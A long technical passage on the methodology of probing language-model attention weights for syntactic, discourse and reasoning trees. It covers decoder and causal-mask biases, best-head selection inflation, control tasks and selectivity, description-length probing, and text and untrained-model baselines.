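In a reasoning problem, the same decoder would tend to split off the statements in the order they appear in the text. If the argument also follows this order, the resulting tree makes it look as if the model works through the steps one by one.

Random weights show only how a method is biased when the weights carry no information. A trained model's weights can shift the result in the opposite direction. In the full test, GPT-2 had a branching gap of −5.20 with DIST and +4.41 with ATTNSPAN, so subtracting 7.27 points from a score would not correct it. MechanisticProbe avoids this particular mechanism because it doesn't compare rows. It reads only the weights from the last position, which can see the whole text.

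A mask can also hide structure. *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to choose syntactic heads without annotated trees. Its trees scored 37.1 to 42.7 for BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, but only 27.2 and 29.1 for two sizes of GPT-2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-2's triangular table of weights, which results from its mask. When other decoding methods chose heads using annotated sentences, GPT-2 reached 38.5 and 39.8. At least part of GPT-2's apparent disagreement with the expected trees therefore came from the method.

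### An example with five statements

If an argument has five statements and each leads to the next, the reference tree is a chain with four edges. A decoder that links each statement to the one before it in the text gets all four edges right without using any attention weights.

When the five statements are in random order, the decoder still returns a chain in the order of the text. Any two given statements are adjacent with probability 2/5, so the decoder recovers on average 40% of the undirected edges, or 1.6 of 4. Directed edges also require the two statements to appear in the right order, which halves the figure to 20%.

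These are the chance values. Five statements form ten pairs, and any tree contains four of them, so a random tree shares on average 40% of its undirected edges with the reference. For $n$ statements the share is $2/n$. With small trees, a score that looks good may therefore be no better than chance.

A causal mask makes a tree even easier to get. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) proved in *StructLens* that if each item after the first must link to exactly one earlier item, every possible choice of links forms a tree. No loop can form because every link goes backwards. A maximum spanning tree algorithm then only has to pick each item's highest-scoring link to an earlier item. They worked with vectors from the residual stream, but the proof holds for any scores with this restriction, including causal attention weights. For five statements, the restriction leaves 24 of the 125 possible undirected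 trees, including the chain in text order.

If the weights are pure noise, as in the earlier three-statement example, the chance that a statement links to the previous one falls from 1 for the second statement to 1/4 for the fifth. For a chain of five statements written in order, the expected score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or 52%.

If attention instead concentrates on the first token of the text, as it does in many heads, all the other statements link to the first statement, which contains that token, and form a star. The star shares only the edge between the first two statements with the chain, so it scores 25%. If the reference tree were also a star, for instance because four facts all combine with a rule at the start of the text, the same attention would score 100%.

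| How each statement gets its link | Chain in text order | Chain after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Always to the previous statement | 100% | 40% |
| To the earlier statement with the strongest weight, weights random | 52% | 40% |
| Always to the first statement | 25% | 40% |

Both shapes occur in real studies of longer texts. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* looked for the utterance that each utterance in a conversation responds to. The model it studied, BART, can attend in both directions, so the researchers set all backward links to zero because nobody can respond to something not yet said. Linking each utterance to the previous one scored 56.8, and the trees from BART's attention, with the head chosen without annotations, scored 56.6. The trees still differed, because BART's attention found about 20% of the links between utterances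 further apart, of which the simple rule finds none, and lost a similar amount on the neighbouring ones.

*Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations* (Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues, 2019) reports star-shaped trees from a network whose attention is built to form a tree over the sentences of a document. In these trees, which the paper calls vacuous, the root is one of the first two or last two sentences, and every other sentence attaches directly to it. Their share ranged from 14% to 100% across five datasets. In restaurant and shop reviews it was 73%, and the root sentence often contained the reviewer's verdict or star rating. The network had found the most useful sentence for its task, and the tree format made this look like a structure of the whole text.

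### Trees from random tables

A spanning tree decoder must return a tree even when the weights contain no tree structure. *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers* (Xiao, Huber and Carenini, 2021) measured how well such trees score by running three decoders on ten random tables of weights. The texts were newspaper articles averaging 57 clauses, for which linguists had drawn trees connecting the clauses.

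On noise, the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, which allows links to cross, found the right parent for 1.7% of clauses, as expected from guessing among about 57 possible parents. The Eisner algorithm, which forbids crossing links, found the right parent for 11.2% on the same kind of noise. Forbidding crossings makes links between neighbouring clauses more likely, and more than half of the links in the reference trees connect neighbours.

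Requiring each sentence to form its own part of the tree had a larger effect, raising the random scores to 18.7% and 20.3%. For trees of nested phrases, the same rule raised the random score from 58.6 to 74.1, while the trained models in the comparison scored between 74.6 and 76.7. Almost all of this result came from knowing where the sentences end. The rule is sensible if the goal is to produce good trees, but it gives the decoder information that the attention weights may not contain.

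How much a model appears to have learned also depends on the algorithm that extracts the tree. In one summarizer, the first layer's weights scored 23.7% with the Eisner algorithm and 21.6% with Chu-Liu-Edmonds. However, the Eisner score was only 12.5 points above its random baseline, while the Chu-Liu-Edmonds score was 19.9 points above its own. The second layer scored 4.8% with the Eisner algorithm, well below the random baseline. Its weights were clearly not random, but their pattern led the algorithm away from the reference tree.

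### Reporting the best of many heads

Researchers often extract a tree from each head and report the highest score. This inflates the result even if no single decoder is biased. Suppose the scores of 384 independent heads, the number in the larger version of BERT, are normally distributed with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The highest score will on average be about 2.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head will score about 32% by chance.

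If each head has a 20% probability of being right on each of 100 links, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 4% in the heads' scores. With 10,000 links it would be 0.4%, and the best head would score only about 21%. Chance therefore inflates the best head's score most when the test set is small or the relation is rare. Htut and colleagues report the highest accuracy among all 384 heads for each grammatical relation. For clausal subjects, as in "that he left surprised me", every figure in their results is a multiple of 1/27, so the test set apparently contained only 27 cases. The best head scored 48.1% before BERT was trained further on a logical inference task and 63.0% afterward, a difference of four cases.

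In practice, heads are not independent, and some differ in what they track. Xiao and colleagues found that one head of a summarizer scored 34.5% on one dataset, against an average of 19.5% for all heads. The same head also came first on two other datasets. If all 48 heads were equally good, one head would come first on all three datasets by luck about once in 2,300 cases. But a head that simply attends to a favourable position would also come first every time, so the repeated result makes luck unlikely but doesn't rule out positional bias.

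The usual protection against picking a head that scores well by luck is to choose it on one set of examples and score it on another. In the study of dialogues, BART was first trained to put shuffled sentences in order. Of its 192 heads, the best on the test data scored 59.5, and a head chosen with 50 other annotated dialogues scored 59.3, so luck had added very little. With fewer examples, the choice becomes unreliable. For the dialogues whose reference trees have no crossing links, heads chosen with 10 examples scored 61.6 on average, slightly less than the 62.0 for always linking each utterance to the previous one.

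Choosing heads on held-out sentences still relies on help from the reference trees. Li and colleagues compared the same decoder with and without annotated sentences for choosing heads. Averaged over eight models, it scored 43.3 with them and 28.8 without, while always branching to the right scored 39.4. Their own selection method, which also needs no annotated trees, averaged 36.9. Attention therefore appeared to beat the right-branching tree only when annotated sentences were used to choose the heads. Those sentences did not create the patterns in the heads, but they were needed to identify which of the many possible trees to report.

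Selecting heads without annotations can also go wrong. Li and colleagues first ranked heads by how similar the attention weights were within each phrase. A head that gives every word the same weights, for example by always attending to one token, would rank first. When they also rewarded differences between phrases, the ranking favoured heads in which each word attends to itself or its neighbour, so they balanced the two criteria according to phrase length.

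*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) also selects the best head for each grammatical relation, here in causal models. It chooses heads by recall and combines them into one attachment score.

### Checking and correcting a probe

The easiest check is to run the whole procedure on random numbers. The researcher should fill a table with random weights, apply the model's mask, then pool the weights, choose heads and decode the tree exactly as in the real experiment. If the published score is the best of 384 heads, the baseline should also be the best of 384 random tables. Giving random scores only to the decoder would leave out the effects of the mask and of head selection.

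Changing the order of the input tests whether the score depends on a favourable arrangement. This is difficult for syntax because a model trained on normal English cannot read it backwards, so measuring the branching gap requires training a second model on reversed text. It is easier for reasoning problems. The facts and rules about Erin mean the same in any order, so one can shuffle whole statements without changing the model or the reference tree. The numbers in Hou and colleagues' first task already come in random order, so a decoder that favours particular positions gains no advantage there. Written-out reasoning is harder to shuffle, since a step that refers to an earlier result makes little sense if it comes before that result.

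Sakajo and colleagues shuffled single tokens and short word sequences in the input to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The resulting trees had fewer connected pieces that covered an unbroken stretch of text. The decoder was the same in both cases, so the original pieces must have depended on the natural word order. But shuffling tokens also destroys the meaning, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of word order from that of content as cleanly as shuffling complete premises would.

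Changing what a biased decoder scores can often fix it. Dyer and colleagues suggest scoring the gaps between words, or whole phrases, instead of the words. Once the algorithm cuts at a gap, that gap is gone and cannot force the next cut, so the algorithm can produce any binary tree. DIST works this way.

Mabona et al. (2019), in *Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing*, found a similar fault in a trained parser for document structure. When they gave its search algorithm a model with no preference for any tree, the algorithm returned mostly left-branching trees, and the bias grew with text length. The algorithm considered partial trees with fewer merging steps first and often ran out of space before it reached the others. When they changed it to compare only partial trees with equal numbers of steps, the unlabelled score of the same trained model rose from 60.8 to 67.6, because the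 old search had been discarding trees that the model rated higher.

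## What do control tasks and selectivity show about a tree probe?

A run on random weights can expose a bias in the decoder. But a trained probe learns from examples with known trees, and it may produce the expected tree because it has memorised which labels go with which inputs. A high score is then poor evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise. They train the probe a second time on the same inputs with random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

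### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* requires a control task to have structure and randomness. Structure means that the label depends only on the word, so every occurrence of "cat" has the same label. Randomness means that each word's label is drawn independently at random. In the part-of-speech version, "cat" might be labelled a verb and "ran" a number throughout the data. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise the word from its vector and recall the label. If the word did not occur in training, the probe can only guess.

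The comparison is informative only if the control task's labels have structure. If every occurrence of a word had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences, so powerful and weak probes would both score at chance.

For syntax trees, the label is the position of a word's parent. Since sentences differ in length, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word one of three behaviours: it attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. In "the dog chased a cat", this might attach "the" to "cat", "dog" and "cat" to themselves, and "chased" and "a" to "the". These links do not form a tree, which doesn't matter because they score each word separately and use no decoder. A probe that always chose the same behaviour would be right about a third of the time.

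They tested several probes on vectors from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. The bilinear probe scores word $j$ as the parent of word $i$ with $h_j^\top A\,h_i$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the words' vectors and $A$ is a trained matrix. The other probes are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe | Real parents | Control task | Selectivity |
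|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Dropout blanks out random parts of the input during training, and weight decay penalises large parameters. (The paper's running text gives the plain bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

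The network with one hidden layer beats the plain bilinear probe by 3.3 points on real parents and by 10.6 points on arbitrary behaviours, so its extra accuracy on real parents may come from memorising words rather than from finding more syntax in ELMo. The negative selectivity doesn't show that ELMo lacks syntax. Hewitt and Liang suspect that a bilinear probe can't extract some of the syntactic information, in which case part of the 3.3-point gain does reflect syntax in ELMo.

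Most of the probes had far more capacity than they needed. For parts of speech, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy only from 97.3% to 97.2% but raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, helped the bilinear probe but did little for the networks.

### Why attention weights need other controls

An ELMo vector has about a thousand numbers, from which a probe can easily identify the word. Attention weights carry much less information. MechanisticProbe describes each statement in few-shot LLaMA by 19 numbers, one for each remaining layer, and two quite different statements can have nearly the same 19 numbers. If the control heights depend on the wording of the statements, the probe may have no way to recover that wording. In that case, control accuracy stays near chance and selectivity is high, even for a probe with ample capacity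 to memorise.

Probes differ in how much of a statement's wording they can recover from attention weights. The wording affects the weights through the queries and keys, and the linear classifier of Clark and colleagues receives 288 weights for every pair of words (144 heads in both directions). One can test a probe by training it to identify the statement, or something simpler such as its last word. If it fails, a control based on wording is uninformative.

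Position is much easier to read from attention weights because of the causal mask and the heads that favour the first or the most recent tokens. A tree probe therefore needs controls that measure how much it gains from position.

### Three ways to relabel the statements

Suppose that statement $i$ has the wording $w_i$, stands at position $p_i$ in its text and has the real height $y_i$. Three sets of control labels are then

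$$\tilde y_i = C(w_i), \qquad \tilde y_i = D(p_i), \qquad \tilde y_i = y_{\pi(i)}$$

For the first, each wording $w$ gets a random height $C(w)$. For example, "Erin is cold" might have height 1 in every problem that contains it. The random heights should follow the proportions of the real ones, and each wording must keep the same height in the training and test data. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with statements in place of words. Many rules will occur in only one or two problems, so even a perfect memoriser may score low.

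The second control task assigns a random height $D(p)$ to each position. For example, the first statement might always have height 1 and the next two height 0. The probe can succeed only by identifying each statement's position. With few positions, the random draw needs to be repeated, because four positions and two heights allow only 16 assignments, and two of those give every position the same height.

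The third control task keeps the real heights but shuffles them among statements at the same position in different problems. The permutation $\pi$ shuffles the heights separately in the training and test data. Each position keeps its proportion of each height, but the heights no longer depend on the individual problem. Suppose height 0 belongs to 80% of the statements at the first position, 50% at the second and 20% at the third. A probe that knows only the position can be right 70% of the time. If the real probe scores 72%, its selectivity is about 2 points, and nearly all of its success could come from position.

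| Control labels | What the probe can use to predict them | What selectivity then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random height per wording | The identity of the statement | Success beyond memorising statements |
| Random height per position | The exact position | Success beyond memorising positions |
| Real heights shuffled within each position | How common each height is at each position | Whether the probe separates heights at the same position |

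The two controls for position come from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026). Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden-state vectors from a model's written reasoning, inserted each into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict this from the vector. Vectors from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating each vector's position in the reasoning.

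They measured the probability that the probe ranks a successful vector above an unsuccessful one, where chance is 0.5. The table gives averages over 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position therefore accounts for only a small part of the average score, but its share varies considerably between tasks. In LLaMA, the probe scored 0.877 on an object-counting task and 0.879 on multi-step arithmetic. With shuffled labels, the scores were about 0.53 and 0.70, so position accounted for much more of the arithmetic score. Mehrafarin and Konstas also gave each control probe the same regularisation as the real probe and kept all vectors from one question in the same part of the data. A tree probe should follow both rules, since statements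 from the same problem share much of their context.

If a probe uses a spanning tree decoder, its control labels also need to form a tree. Heights or links shuffled one by one may not, and the decoder could then never return them all, which would lower control accuracy for a reason unrelated to how well the probe can memorize. Giving each problem the whole reference tree of another problem with the same number of statements avoids this. If a probe has no trained parameters and only picks the best attention head, that choice has to be repeated on the control trees. The best head's score there shows how much the choice alone can achieve.

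No relabelling can help if a statement's position in the text largely determines its height in the tree. If every text listed its facts first and its rules afterwards, statements at the same position would nearly all have the same height. Shuffling the heights among those statements would change almost no labels, so the control would be as easy as the real task and selectivity would be near zero for any probe. Putting the statements in random order before running the model fixes this.

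### A random-model baseline is a different check

Hou and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang and describe their own comparison as "a random probe baseline as the control task". A control task keeps the trained network but replaces the labels, to measure how readily the probe learns labels that have nothing to do with reasoning. Hou and colleagues instead keep the real labels and compare the trained network with an untrained one, which shows how much of the tree the probe can recover without anything the model learned.

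The difference matters when training creates a shortcut for the probe. Suppose a trained LLaMA gives a distinctive share of its attention to the start of the text and an untrained one does not. A probe could use this to tell positions apart in the trained model only. Subtracting the random-model baseline would not remove that advantage, but a control that shuffles heights within each position would reveal it.

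Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran both checks on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*, using part-of-speech tagging. They compared two classifiers with a prompting method, which trains artificial tokens to make GPT-2 itself output the label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe | Trained, real labels | Trained, control labels | Untrained, real labels | Untrained, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
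| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8, but the largest gap between the trained and the untrained network, at 81.1 points against 46.1 and 50.7. A researcher who ran only one of these checks could rank prompting worst or best, depending on the check.

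*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues, to the contrary, that randomly changing the labels is equivalent to randomly changing the representations. This claim is about estimating how much information the representations hold about the labels. The reversed ranking in GPT-2 is a good reason to run both controls when the goal is to learn where a probe's success comes from.

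### Control accuracy depends on the model too

The same table raises a problem for selectivity itself, because control accuracy depends on which network supplies the input. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan replaced GPT-2 with an untrained copy, control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for the neural network probe and from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting. Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, since the labels are random. If only the probe mattered, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

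The model does not contain the random labels, but the probe also has to recognise the words, and some representations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that the first layer makes words easier to identify and that the probe used this.

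Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same model, and can mislead in comparisons between models. If finetuning made LLaMA's attention less dependent on position, accuracy on the position controls would fall and selectivity would rise, even if the heights were no easier to read from the weights than before. Reporting both accuracies along with their difference lets readers see which one changed.

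Li and Sachan later co-wrote MechanisticProbe. Their doubts about control tasks may partly explain why it uses an untrained network instead.

### Does a nearest-neighbour classifier limit the probe?

Hou and colleagues chose a nearest-neighbour classifier to "limit the amount of information the probe learns". It has no parameters to fit, but it stores every training example with its label. With a single neighbour, it classifies all its training examples correctly even if the labels are random, provided no two examples have identical inputs. From a sample of 1,024 questions with 24 statements each, it would store up to 24,576 examples of 19 numbers each. With enough examples and a suitable number of neighbours, it approaches the best possible classifier for its input, so its capacity grows with the data.

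A nearest-neighbour classifier can also memorise positions better than a linear classifier. Suppose eight positions lie in order along a line in the space of attention weights, and their control labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. A linear classifier can split the line only once, so it gets at most five of the eight right. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds stored examples from the same position and gets all eight right, so it would be the less selective of the two by this control.

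The input does limit MechanisticProbe. The classifier for the number task receives 12 attention weights per number but not the number itself, so it cannot sort the list on its own. It can still use any regular connection between weights and labels, including one that arises from position. The random order of the numbers removes this positional shortcut in the number task, but for ProofWriter only a control or a reshuffled text could rule it out.

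### The case against weak probes

Some researchers reject the preference for limited probes altogether. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which the input reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$T$ is the label, for instance a height, and $R$ is the input to the probe. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains for an ideal predictor given $R$. A real probe $q$ has a larger average loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$, so it gives only a lower bound on the information that $R$ holds about $T$. With two equally common heights, $H(T)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.6 bits shows that the input holds at least 0.4 bits about the height. Reducing the loss to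 0.3 bits raises that bound to 0.7. The better probe always gives the tighter bound, so one should use the best available, however complex. On this view, it is "a false dichotomy" to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

A weak probe can miss information that a model's hidden states contain. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a reasoning model's final answer from its hidden states partway through its written reasoning. Linear probes on single positions did little better than chance, but a probe that learned to weight and combine all positions so far could often predict the answer early on. (They call it an "attention probe", but the attention is the probe's own, and it does not read the model's attention weights.) With only the linear probes, they might have concluded that the hidden states did not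 yet contain the answer.

But mutual information is a poor guide to whether a model reasons, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves explain why. They prove that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, assuming that no two inputs produce the same vectors. In ProofWriter, a logic program can work out the proofs from the text alone. The text therefore contains the information about the reference tree, and so does any network state from which one could recover the text, even if the network has done no inference. Attention weights usually contain less information than the full text, but the same principle applies. A powerful enough probe might do the reasoning that the researcher wants to attribute to the model. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which a complex enough mapping matched even a randomly initialised network to a chosen algorithm.

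What matters for a tree probe is therefore how easily one can read the tree from the weights. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that ease of extraction needs a formal definition. They also propose a control of their own, the gain:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

The function $c$ keeps only part of the input. In the experiments, it kept the word and dropped its context. For parts of speech, BERT gave higher estimates than this control in only five of eleven languages. For a tree probe, $c$ could keep only the position of each statement. The gain would then be the information about height that the weights contain beyond position, which is close to what the shuffle within positions measures.

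### Counting bits instead of errors

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes one way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the attention weights, but only Alice has the heights, and she wants to send Bob the heights in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe's predictions to shorten the message. If the probe gives the correct height a probability of 0.5, sending that height takes 1 bit. If it gives 0.9, sending the height takes 0.15 bits. Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, so the bits needed to describe the probe also count.

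In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ the size of the first block, $B$ the number of blocks, $y_j$ the label of statement $j$, $x_j$ its attention weights, and $q_{b-1}$ the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$.

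For example, if each of 1,000 statements has one of two possible heights, the message takes about 237 bits when the probe gives the correct height a probability of 0.9 after seeing 100 examples, and about 830 bits when it needs 800 examples to reach that probability. The final accuracy is the same, but the heights were much harder to learn in the second case. The other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's parameters.

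Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's control task for parts of speech. On ELMo's first layer, a neural network reached 97.5% accuracy on the real labels and 91.9% on the control labels, a modest gap. The variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the control labels. On the word vectors below that layer, the network was more accurate on the control labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative, but the real labels still took fewer kilobits (163 against 267). Code length also changed little across ten probe designs, whereas selectivity depends heavily on the design.

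The online code would suit MechanisticProbe because its classifier has no parameters to send. The share of neighbours with each label could serve as that label's probability, as long as no share is zero. The controls would still be needed, because heights that follow from position also compress well.

One would therefore compare the code length of the real heights with that of heights shuffled within each position. Researchers still use this kind of probe, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

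### What high selectivity leaves unproved

A control rules out only shortcuts that would also work on the control. If the question is whether Erin is rough, the useful statements are "Erin is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are rough", and each shares a word with the question. A head that attends to repeated words would favour both without any inference. Shuffling labels within positions would not expose this shortcut, because word overlap varies among statements at the same position.

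One can extend the shuffle to such cases by exchanging labels only among statements that also have the same number of words in common with the question. If the probe still does better on the real labels, this kind of overlap cannot be the whole explanation. But each added condition makes the groups smaller, and a statement alone in its group keeps its real label. This makes the control easier and selectivity lower, so the check needs a lot of data.

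For the heights in ProofWriter, the most important check of this kind would shuffle heights separately among facts and among rules, but this is nearly impossible at depth 1, where facts usually have height 0 and rules height 1. The shuffle changes hardly any labels, so selectivity is close to zero whatever the probe's score. The data therefore cannot distinguish a model that orders its steps from one that merely attends differently to sentences beginning with "if". Deeper questions could distinguish them, because they have rules at different heights, such as B and C in the example of Erin, but Hou and colleagues left those questions out.

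Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the heights can be read from the weights. Interventions are needed to test whether the model uses the heights. Low selectivity also doesn't prove that the information is absent. On a task about causal judgements, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe for Qwen scored 0.524, with a selectivity of −0.021 against random labels per position and 0.042 against shuffled labels. But when they used the same successful and unsuccessful vectors to build a separate direction for each question, and turned the model's state towards it, accuracy rose from 56% to 86%. The two groups of vectors differed in a way that affected the answer, but a single linear probe for all questions could barely separate them.

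## Could the text or an untrained network give the same score?

Besides changing the labels, one can replace the trained network with something simpler and compare the scores. The replacement can be features of the text, such as the order and length of the statements, or an untrained network of the same design. If the replacement scores as well as the trained network, the trained network's score is not evidence of reasoning.

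### Clues in a ProofWriter problem

Zhong and colleagues print a complete ProofWriter problem. Its 14 facts come first and have three words each, as in "Fiona is cold". Its nine rules follow and have 4 to 12 words each, as in "If someone is cold then they are green". In this problem, either position or word count is enough to separate the facts from the rules.

That is a serious problem for one-step proofs, in which the fact usually has height 0 and the rule height 1. The proof that Fiona is green combines the two statements just quoted, and counting their words is enough to give both heights. If every one-step problem looked like this, counting words would reach a macro-F1 of 100%, higher than the 90.5% that few-shot LLaMA's attention weights reached on problems with 24 statements.

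A single problem doesn't show how the whole dataset is laid out. The rule "Nice people are smart" has only four words, so length would be a less reliable way to tell rules from facts where the facts are longer. Shuffling the statements would remove the clue from order, but facts and rules would still differ in form.

Word overlap matters more for selecting the useful statements. In the same problem, 10 of the 23 statements contain "Fiona" or "green", including the two useful ones. Labeling all ten as useful gives an $F_1$ of 0.33 for "useful" and 0.76 for "useless", so the macro-F1 is 55%. This is close to the probe's scores on LLaMA with 24 statements (53% few-shot, 57% finetuned).

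A slightly better rule keeps only facts about Fiona and rules that end in "green". Four statements remain:

- Fiona is cold.
- Fiona is kind.
- If someone is cold then they are green.
- Nice people are green.

The macro-F1 rises to 81%, still without any reasoning. Choosing between the four requires noticing that "cold" links the first and the third. A test of reasoning should therefore compare useful statements with irrelevant ones that match the question equally well.

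### How pooling carries length into the scores

The probe isn't given the length of a statement directly, but its input can still depend on length, because MechanisticProbe apparently takes the mean attention weight over a statement's tokens. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.3 to one token in a statement and almost nothing to the others. The mean is then 0.10 for a three-token fact and 0.03 for a ten-token rule. A classifier can learn from this difference that high values mean height 0, even though the model attended equally strongly to one token in each statement.

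*Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* adds the weights up, which avoids this problem but creates the opposite one, because longer statements get higher totals. If every token received a weight of 0.005, the sum would be 0.015 for the three-token fact and 0.05 for the ten-token rule, while the mean would be 0.005 for both.

An untrained network is much closer to this even spread, at least after averaging over heads, because it has not learned to concentrate on particular words. Mean pooling should then reveal little about length. The length clue appears when training makes attention uneven, so subtracting an untrained network's score does not remove it. One could check for the clue by padding the facts with harmless words until they are as long as the rules, or by comparing only statements of equal length.

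The number of statements in a problem could also produce a misleading correlation between accuracy and the height score. Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems and found a correlation of 0.71 between LLaMA's accuracy and the height score. Both tend to fall as the input gets longer, so if the samples mixed short and long problems, those with more short ones would have scored higher on both simply because of length. However, the selection score falls even more steeply with length, and its correlation with the height score across the samples was practically zero. If length explained the 0.71, these two scores should have been correlated as well. Repeating the analysis with problems of a single length would be more convincing.

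### Do such clues explain the ARC result?

On ARC, the selection score was 97 although LLaMA answered only 56% of the questions correctly. The macro-F1 behind this score was 98.8%, against 51.2% for the untrained network. This gap rules out clues that any network of this design would pass on to the probe, but the probe could still be relying on vocabulary. If a question is about magnets and the irrelevant statements are about plants and planets, a trained head that attends to related words will pick out the useful statements whether or not the model can solve the problem. That would explain both the high selection score and the many wrong answers, but so would a model that recognises the relevant premises and then fails to combine them.

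Hou and colleagues report no text baseline for ARC, so we don't know whether the text alone would give the same score. An easy test would be to rank the statements by the number of words they share with the question and its answer options. If this ranking scored close to 98%, the attention weights would add almost nothing to word matching. A score near 50% would rule out simple word matching, but not matching by topic. Ruling out topic matching would require taking the irrelevant statements from other questions on the same topic.

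### Position and untrained networks as baselines for BERT

Studies of syntax have compared text baselines with untrained networks on the same data. Htut and colleagues compared the best BERT head for each grammatical relation with two baselines. The positional baseline always predicts the most common distance between parent and child for that relation, so for adjectives it might always choose the next word. They also ran the whole procedure on a BERT with random weights.

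The last two columns below apply MechanisticProbe's normalised score to their figures, once with each baseline. All values are percentages.

| Relation | BERT | Position only | Untrained BERT | Score over position | Score over untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a verb | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 | 34 | 53 |
| Object of a verb | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 | 77 | 84 |
| Adjective with a noun | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 | 25 | 82 |
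| Adverb | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 | 12 | 58 |
| Adverbial clause | 26.6 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 18 | 15 |

The choice of baseline hardly matters for objects, where BERT clearly does more than count words, but it decides the result for adjectives. There, BERT does far better than an untrained network, but a rule that ignores what the words mean can match most of its success. Position was the harder baseline to beat for 14 of the 15 relations in the study. The exception is the adverbial clause, as in "she left because it rained", where the distance to the parent varies a lot.

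Whole trees did worse than single relations. When Htut and colleagues extracted a complete tree from each head, the best trees were clearly better than those from an untrained BERT but barely better than a tree that always branches to the right, even though only BERT's decoder received the correct root. They conclude that some heads specialise in single relations but that no head parses whole sentences much better than the right-branching tree.

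Clark and colleagues compared their trained classifier with similar baselines. The table shows the percentage of words for which each version found the right parent.

| Input | Correct parents |
|---|---|
| None (always the word to the right) | 26 |
| Words and their distance, without BERT | 58 |
| Words and attention from an untrained BERT | 30 |
| Attention from BERT | 61 |
| Words and attention from BERT | 77 |

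With BERT's attention the probe scored 77, which is 47 points more than with the untrained network (30) and 19 points more than with only the words and their distance. The 19-point gain is the better estimate of what attention adds to the text, and it is still large. Attention without the words scored only 3 points more than words and distance without attention, but that gap is hard to interpret because the two versions have different inputs.

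The untrained BERT in this comparison kept its trained word and position vectors, but its other weights were random. It still did far worse than the simple network that was given the words and the distance between them. The classifier uses the words only to weight the heads, which can't help much if the heads contain nothing useful.

Training also produces heads that attend by position. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that give more than half of their weight, on average, to the previous token, and five that give that much to the next token. Such heads will link many adjectives and articles to their nouns without using grammar. There is no reason to expect these heads in an untrained network, so comparing against one can be a much weaker test than comparing against a rule based on position.

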